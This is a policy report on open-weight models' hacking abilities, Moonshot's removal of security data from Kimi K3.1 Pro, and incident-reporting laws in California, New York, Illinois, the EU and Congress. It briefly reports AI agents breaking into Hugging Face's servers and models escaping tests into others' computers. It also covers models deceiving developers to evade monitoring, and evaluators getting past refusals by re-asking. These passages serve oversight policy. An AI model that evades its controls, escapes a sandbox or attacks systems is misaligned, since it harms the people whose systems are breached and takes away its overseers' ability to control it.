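Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

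*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at hacking as post-training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. Kimi K3 had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

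So extra training would have added 57.5 points, and removing the data took away only about a sixth of that gain. The effect was larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But anyone with the weights can train the model on security material again and may recover some of what Moonshot removed.

The test is Moonshot's own and is probably easier than ExploitBench, since K3 ran its own code in a third of Moonshot's tasks and in none of ExploitBench's. An attacker who must find a flaw without a hint would presumably do worse than 81%. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative than the absolute score, because both faced the same tasks.

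Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this because the comparison relies on the internal test.

If Moonshot keeps to its aim, closed models will set an upper limit on the hacking ability of its open ones, and reports on closed models will become a better guide to what those open models can do. But the limit will rise whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. Chinese policy could also stop open models from following closed ones. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. If posting weights counted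 as an export, Chinese developers might have to keep their best hacking models closed.

### What a government would have predicted

An official who had read only the reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 could have correctly concluded that open models would learn to write working exploits and attack whole networks. Open models have also tended to reach milestones in the same order as closed ones. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of the company's hacking tests at the end of 2025. Closed models then began to make progress, and Irregular sees K3 as following the same path. It also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of a long attack.

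The timing would have been harder to predict. Axios reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In July K3 still looked weak at the hardest part of exploit-writing. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, to be well behind the strongest closed models. Yet K3's score on Moonshot's test more than doubled in the three months after its release, without a new base model. A warning based on an average lag would have misled hospitals about how long they had.

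The official would also not have foreseen how much less the open models cost to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long run of the network exercise with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, so those runs are not equivalent. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A criminal could therefore afford to try many more targets than the official would expect from the closed developer's report.

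No closed developer's report could have revealed that Moonshot would remove security data, either. An official who assumed that the next open model would match the closed frontier would have slightly overestimated K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and the error could have been much larger if Moonshot had filtered its data more strictly.

### Where the prediction can fail

Distillation complicates any forecast. A developer distils a closed model by sending it a great many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) records the US government's accusation that Moonshot built K3 this way. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, named Anthropic's Fable as the model that Moonshot copied. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

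It is unclear how much Moonshot relied on distillation to build K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had only weeks to distill the public version. If distillation is common, governments get less time to prepare, but reports on closed models become better evidence of what open models will do, because the open models are trained partly on the closed models' outputs.

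Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others, which The Decoder suggests as a possible explanation for K3's poor results on exploits. One plausible reason is that a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier none to learn from. Such refusals offer limited protection, since Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to training data and practice tasks.

Safeguards make closed developers' records of misuse a poor guide to open models. The closed models on sale have safeguards, which CAISI and AISI switched off for their comparison. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Governments would learn more about open models from tests of closed models with the safeguards off than from records of misuse.

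Users may also change an open model after its release, sometimes in ways they don't intend. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people who adapt a model for harmless work can accidentally weaken its safety training. Licences offer little protection. Meta's open models allegedly ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it. Better software around a model can also improve what it can do, and AISI thinks its tests slightly understate open models' abilities because it did not tune its setup for them.

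Finally, some closed models may never have an open equal. Leading developers sometimes keep their strongest models private, as Epoch notes, so a lag measured from public release leaves out the time when only the developer had the capability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will dominate at least one technical area, perhaps by training continuously on user feedback. Open-weight developers can also keep some models closed. Alibaba has released many open models but offered its larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

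A government can correct a bad forecast by testing the open model, sometimes before anyone can download it. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their test results on it on 23 July. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models does not so far cover open ones.

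## What must developers report, to whom and how soon?

The White House review is voluntary for developers. California's SB 53 has imposed legal duties on them since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have copied much of the law, and the EU has separate rules.

The California legislature wrote the early-warning argument into SB 53. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it states that incident reports are meant to let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. It also concedes that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

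### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second would need about four months to do that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

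Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that spends billions on training but earns little must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it does not need a safety framework and the law sets no fine for failing to report.

The law does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, which a developer does by posting the weights. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. That would include foreign developers such as Moonshot, if its models were trained with enough computation, though California might struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

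Someone who downloads a large model and retrains it with little computing power to remove the safeguards probably falls outside the law, because the law counts people as frontier developers only if they themselves have used, or plan to use, the required amount of computing power.

### Frameworks and model reports

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover internal deployment and explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does when a model has such a capability, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

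A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a model report, which the law calls a "transparency report", no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. A delay like the one before Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results would now be illegal for a covered model.

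Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could give the earliest warning of any report the law requires, since a developer may send one long before it releases the model. But they concern the risks of using the model inside the company, such as the model getting around oversight, so a capability that is dangerous mainly in customers'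 hands might not appear in one.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of an incident depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

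- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. So a developer cannot dismiss its model's advice on making a weapon because a downloadable model gives the same advice. Without the condition that the source not be a foundation model, closed developers could have stopped counting a hazard as soon as open models posed it too.

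A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

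Deception is the only incident that developers must report even if no harm has occurred. If a thief copies the weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, even though it could reduce the open-weight lag to zero. A developer also does not have to file an incident report when testing shows that its model can help design a pathogen. The public may first learn of that from the transparency report.

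The deception category is also difficult to apply. In a commentary on one of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, the Institute for Law & AI points out that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's intent. An agent that bypasses a restriction may just be using every available means to finish its task.

### Where California's reports go

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. The developer can amend a report as it learns more.

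The report can be very short. The law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not require a technical account of what went wrong or any advice for defenders. A hospital or software company would need both, so the usefulness of a report depends on how much the developer volunteers.

Developers file reports through an online portal that is also open to the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places the portal under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

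Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the state Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not provide for sending the reports to hospitals, software companies or foreign governments.

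From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, it may be hard to describe them usefully without identifying the company. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that deciding how to sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

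Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies.

SB 53 lets developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of California's if Cal OES decides that the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule need not require them to report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly.

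### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill as introduced, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, in nearly identical words.

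New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California counts from the day of "discovering" the incident but does not define the word. A company that has strong evidence but delays drawing a conclusion would therefore have a weaker excuse in New York. Neither period begins while the evidence goes unread, as it did for about seven months in one of Anthropic's cases.

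The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. This office has more power than Cal OES to adjust the reporting requirements. It can write rules that require further information after an incident, and a large developer needs its agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. It can also accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute, but developers would have to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them.

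Large developers must register with the office, share its running costs and disclose their main owners. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's annual reports on incidents begin in 2028, a year after California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

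Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely resemble those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which also receives the internal-use summaries, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives a 24-hour limit for more urgent cases.

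Illinois's main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could notice that a company had failed to report something, while Cal OES mostly relies on reports from the company, its employees or the public.

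Of the three state laws, Illinois's will take longest to produce information. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, and it covers part of what Belfield wanted governments to know. The Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

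Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
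- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm does not have to approach 50 deaths or $1 billion, but the Act has no category for a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines by type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

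These reports should be more useful to defenders than California's. The Code calls for the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and eventually an analysis of the cause. The AI Office also receives a full model report by the time the model goes on the EU market, including details the developer may omit from the public version. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

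The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which could matter to it in a way that California's $1 million could not. The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that companies hand over.

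| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

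The definitions of a reportable incident affect what a government learns more than the deadlines do. Suppose that in 2028, with all four laws fully in force, a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has copied a frontier model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer that signed it would report to the AI Office by 6 March. The three states would get no incident report. If the thief later used the model in an attack that killed a hospital patient, the theft would become reportable in all three states, but only after the attack.

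### The federal executive order

The US government has no reporting law of this kind. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, instead invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and they can legally decline. The order sets no computing threshold and leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring.

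For early warning, this access has an advantage over a transparency report because officials can test the model themselves before the public has it.

The administration completed a framework for the reviews in August but has not published it. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, but without the text, outsiders can't tell how it defines them or whether a company could avoid review by promising to release the weights later.

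There is a reasonable case for the exemption. American open models such as Amazon's Ergo trail the best closed ones, so officials who review the closed models should already have seen similar capabilities. A month's wait could also drive users from American developers to Chinese open models, which face no American review. And once the weights are public, anyone can test the model, including the government.

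Developers can weaken a dangerous capability in an open model before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but a test after release comes too late to change the model. A review before release need not take long, since CAISI and AISI published their tests of Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

On balance, exempting open models near the frontier looks like a mistake. The burden on developers is a weak argument for exempting anyone from a voluntary scheme, since a company that doesn't want the delay can refuse. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes most restrictions on open models but would accept required evaluations before release. The government could set a capability threshold that leaves out weaker models, and with them most small developers, while still covering open models near the frontier, whose release can't be undone.

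### Bills in Congress

Several bills would create a federal duty to report incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Developers would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, and in the gravest cases the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress. PYMNTS reports that Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism. Reportable incidents include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so developers could have to report an incident even if no one had been injured.

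Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the much more detailed FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the first cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the structure of the state definitions but drops the injury requirement for theft of weights and loss of control. Under this bill, a developer would have to report the 1 March theft by 4 March even if nobody was hurt.

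Developers would send their reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports sent to Commerce. The maximum fine is again $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could be fined $30 million. The fine would apply to every frontier developer, however small its revenue.

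The bill also has a better test than SB 53 for identifying large developers. A company would qualify if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells very little.

The bill also lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report on the model's risks. A developer that released the weights of a closed model could therefore not always rely on its earlier report. If a developer gave a model only to selected customers under confidentiality for security reasons, it could delay publishing its report, but it would have to get the report to the Under Secretary by the time those customers got access.

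House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that neither bill has passed and that neither would override stronger state laws.

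The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November, when they were still asking experts for comments on the bill's text. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

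## Are reports faster than the spread of open models?

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is weeks shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models, about two months by even the shortest estimates. But the deadline covers only one step between an event inside a company and a response outside it, and most of the other steps have no time limit.

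### The path of a warning

The text of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The developer notices the event | None |
| The developer decides that it is reportable | None of its own |
| The developer files a report | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Cal OES assesses the report | None |
| Cal OES passes it to people who can respond | None, and Cal OES may choose not to |
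| The state publishes something | No publication of individual reports, only a yearly summary for the legislature and governor |

California's law counts the 15-day deadline from discovery, although a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis described it as 15 days "of the incident". A company that notices an incident late can therefore still file on time. A law can't make a company report what it doesn't know, but it can require the company to keep records and review them. The EU partly does this. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission expects developers to track relevant information before anything serious happens, because the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten.

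A warning can also stop at the second step without anyone missing a deadline. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. A Cal OES official told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Companies have previously used narrow definitions to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites research on American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

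After a developer files a report, Cal OES must review it but has no deadline for doing so. CalMatters (2025) points out that the agency may also redact parts of the report before passing it to legislators. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act is unusual in setting a deadline for the receiving agency, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious cases. The EU's reporting template could also save time, because developers must include recommended actions for the authorities in their first report. This would give officials with few technical staff a starting point.

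### Two timelines

Suppose a developer puts a closed model with a new hacking ability on sale on 1 March 2027, and the model causes a critical safety incident the same day. When will an open-weight model have the same ability?

Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model with an equal score. (The 93 days he gives for early December include the month after the weights came out.) With a lag that short, the open model would arrive on 4 May 2027. *How far behind are open models?* gives a range of lags for private tests, with an upper end of ten months. With a ten-month lag, the open model would arrive on 1 January 2028, 306 days after the closed one.

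In the fast case, the developer notices the incident immediately and takes the full 15 days it is allowed to report it. In the slow case, the developer takes 60 days to notice the incident and another 15 to report it. Cal OES then tells the legislature nothing until its yearly summary, which is due every 1 January according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

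| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notices | 1 March (day 0) | 30 April (day 60) |
| Cal OES receives the report | 16 March (day 15) | 15 May (day 75) |
| Legislature learns of it | When Cal OES chooses | 1 January 2028 (day 306) |
| Cal OES's warning time, short lag | 49 days | None: 11 days late |
| Cal OES's warning time, long lag | 291 days | 231 days |
| Legislature's warning time, short lag | At most 49 days | None: 242 days late |
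| Legislature's warning time, long lag | At most 291 days | 0 days |

The developer and Cal OES follow the law in both cases. With the short lag, Cal OES goes from seven weeks of warning to none, entirely because the developer noticed late. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking. That lag would give Cal OES about four months of warning even in the slow case, but would still give the legislature none.

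The yearly summary can be quicker or much slower than this, depending on when the incident happens. If it happened on 10 October 2027 and everything else stayed the same, the developer would file on 24 December, and the legislature could read about it on day 83 if Cal OES finished its review within about a week. If it happened on 20 October, the developer would file on 3 January, just after the summary was due, and the legislature would wait until 1 January 2029, 439 days after the incident.

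Both cases assume that the incident happens on the day the model goes on sale. If it happens a month later, Cal OES hears about it a month later in both cases, but in the slow case the legislature still hears about it on 1 January 2028.

### Findings that are not incidents

When a developer finds in testing that its model can write working exploits, it has no incident to report, so the government learns this from the model report at release, or perhaps from an internal-use summary.

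Reporting at release can give governments useful time before open models follow. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. By their account, anyone who took the April announcement seriously had four to five months before the weights came out.

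Governments could have had more warning, because Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks. Published estimates of how far open models lag behind frontier models usually leave out this period of internal use.

A government that waits for the model report at release loses a larger share of its warning time when internal deployment is longer and open models follow sooner. If the developer finds the capability on the first day of a six-week internal deployment and an open model follows 64 days after release, the open model arrives 106 days after the finding. The government loses 42 of those days, or 40%, by waiting. With a ten-month lag, it loses 12%. If the internal deployment lasts six months, the loss rises to 74% with the 64-day lag and 37% with the ten-month lag.

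Quarterly summaries recover less of this than one might expect. If the finding is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary goes out during the six weeks is

42 / 91 ≈ 46%

In the other 54% of cases the model report arrives first. Averaged over all cases, the summary brings the warning forward by

42² / (2 × 91) ≈ 10 days

Monthly summaries would bring the warning forward by about 27 days. For a six-month internal deployment, quarterly summaries would bring it forward by about 137 days on average.

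These figures are optimistic because they assume that the developer writes each summary instantly, includes the finding even if the danger arises mainly from customers' use of the model, and hasn't chosen a longer reporting cycle. The developer can choose a longer cycle by telling the state in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

### How long defences take

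Browser makers can respond within days. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Even a week may be too long, because the researchers gave GLM-5.3 at most 48 hours to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. (They spent about as much on attacking Chrome as on Firefox, some $100,000, without success.) The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw directly to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. A report to Cal OES doesn't have to name a flaw or go to the people who can fix it.

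Other software takes longer to fix. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of fixes for 97 of the flaws, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). The share may be low partly because the project began only in April, so many maintainers had probably had just a few weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" about the data and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details.

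Early access to Mythos Preview seems to have helped Mozilla, which has paid staff to fix security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 of them in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Users then have to install the fix. Anthropic describes the software industry's usual practice as publishing a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. If a vendor takes 30 days to write a fix, the details come out around day 75, which is later than the short lag. Mozilla normally waits several months to publish details because some people are slow to update (*Mozilla's Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

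How long it takes to update DNA-synthesis screening depends on what has changed. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences. If the warning concerns one more known pathogen, they can quickly add it to the list. If AI models can design a toxin that works like a known one but has an unfamiliar sequence, a longer list won't help. Someone then has to develop a new detection method, check that it doesn't block too many legitimate orders, and persuade sellers in many countries to use it. Two months looks far too short for that, and even ten months might not be enough.

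Passing a law takes longer than the usual estimates of how far open models lag behind frontier models. California's SB 53 took 265 days to go from introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September, according to AGORA. It came into force 94 days later. California also had a head start, because legislators had already debated SB 1047 the year before.

The response to the 2026 break-ins shows similar delays. Governor Newsom published recommendations for stronger rules in November, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). A bill that started in early January and took as long as SB 53 would become law in late September 2027, about 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators shouldn't expect to pass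 a law between a warning and the release of the first open model that can do what the warning described. The law could still be worth passing, since it would also apply to later models.

### Would faster reports help?

Wei and Heim suggest that developers could file a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and add details as they investigate. New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU Code both work roughly this way. Under the Code, signatories report what they know and record what is missing.

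Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three would gain 12 days. In the slow case, Cal OES would receive the report on 3 May, one day before the open model, instead of 15 May. If the developer instead noticed the incident in 30 days and kept the 15-day deadline, Cal OES would receive the report on 15 April. A duty to search logs regularly could therefore help more than a shorter deadline, though it would cost developers more.

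Early notices will also be wrong more often. If officials pass one straight to hospitals and the reported incident turns out to be a misconfigured test, the hospitals will have wasted money and may ignore the next notice. This is a reason for officials to check notices before passing them on, but only a weak reason for developers to delay filing them. Officials then need a deadline as well, or their review may use up the time saved by filing early.

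Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are much more common than disasters and can happen before them, which is the argument for reporting them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that rate, ten harmful AI incidents a year would come with as many as 3,000 near misses. The 15-person office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed could handle 1,000 reports at most, so an urgent report might wait behind trivial ones.

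Voluntary reporting wouldn't force developers to file trivial reports, and it has worked very well in aviation. A NASA system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The American railway regulator copied the idea, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing to report as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

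Compulsory reporting of a short list of near misses looks better than either extreme. The list could include the theft of a model's weights and a model's escape from a test into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends expanding incident reporting and refers to "dozens" of recent escapes of this kind. An office of 15 people could read dozens of reports in a year.

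## What have developers' model reports revealed?

Incident reports go to Cal OES in confidence, and a worrying test result doesn't count as an incident. So most of what governments could learn in 2025 and 2026 about where AI capabilities were heading came from model reports and developers' voluntary announcements. The clearest warning was about hacking. The findings on biological weapons were much vaguer, and some of the best evidence on the speed of AI progress came from a disclosure outside any model report.

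### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a model report for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it had decided not to release generally (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic reported that the model could find "zero-days" (flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working exploits with very little human help.

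Some of the evidence came from standard tests. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of each of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software and has to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% at the first attempt, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. Cybench can't measure progress beyond a perfect score, so it will give no warning about later models.

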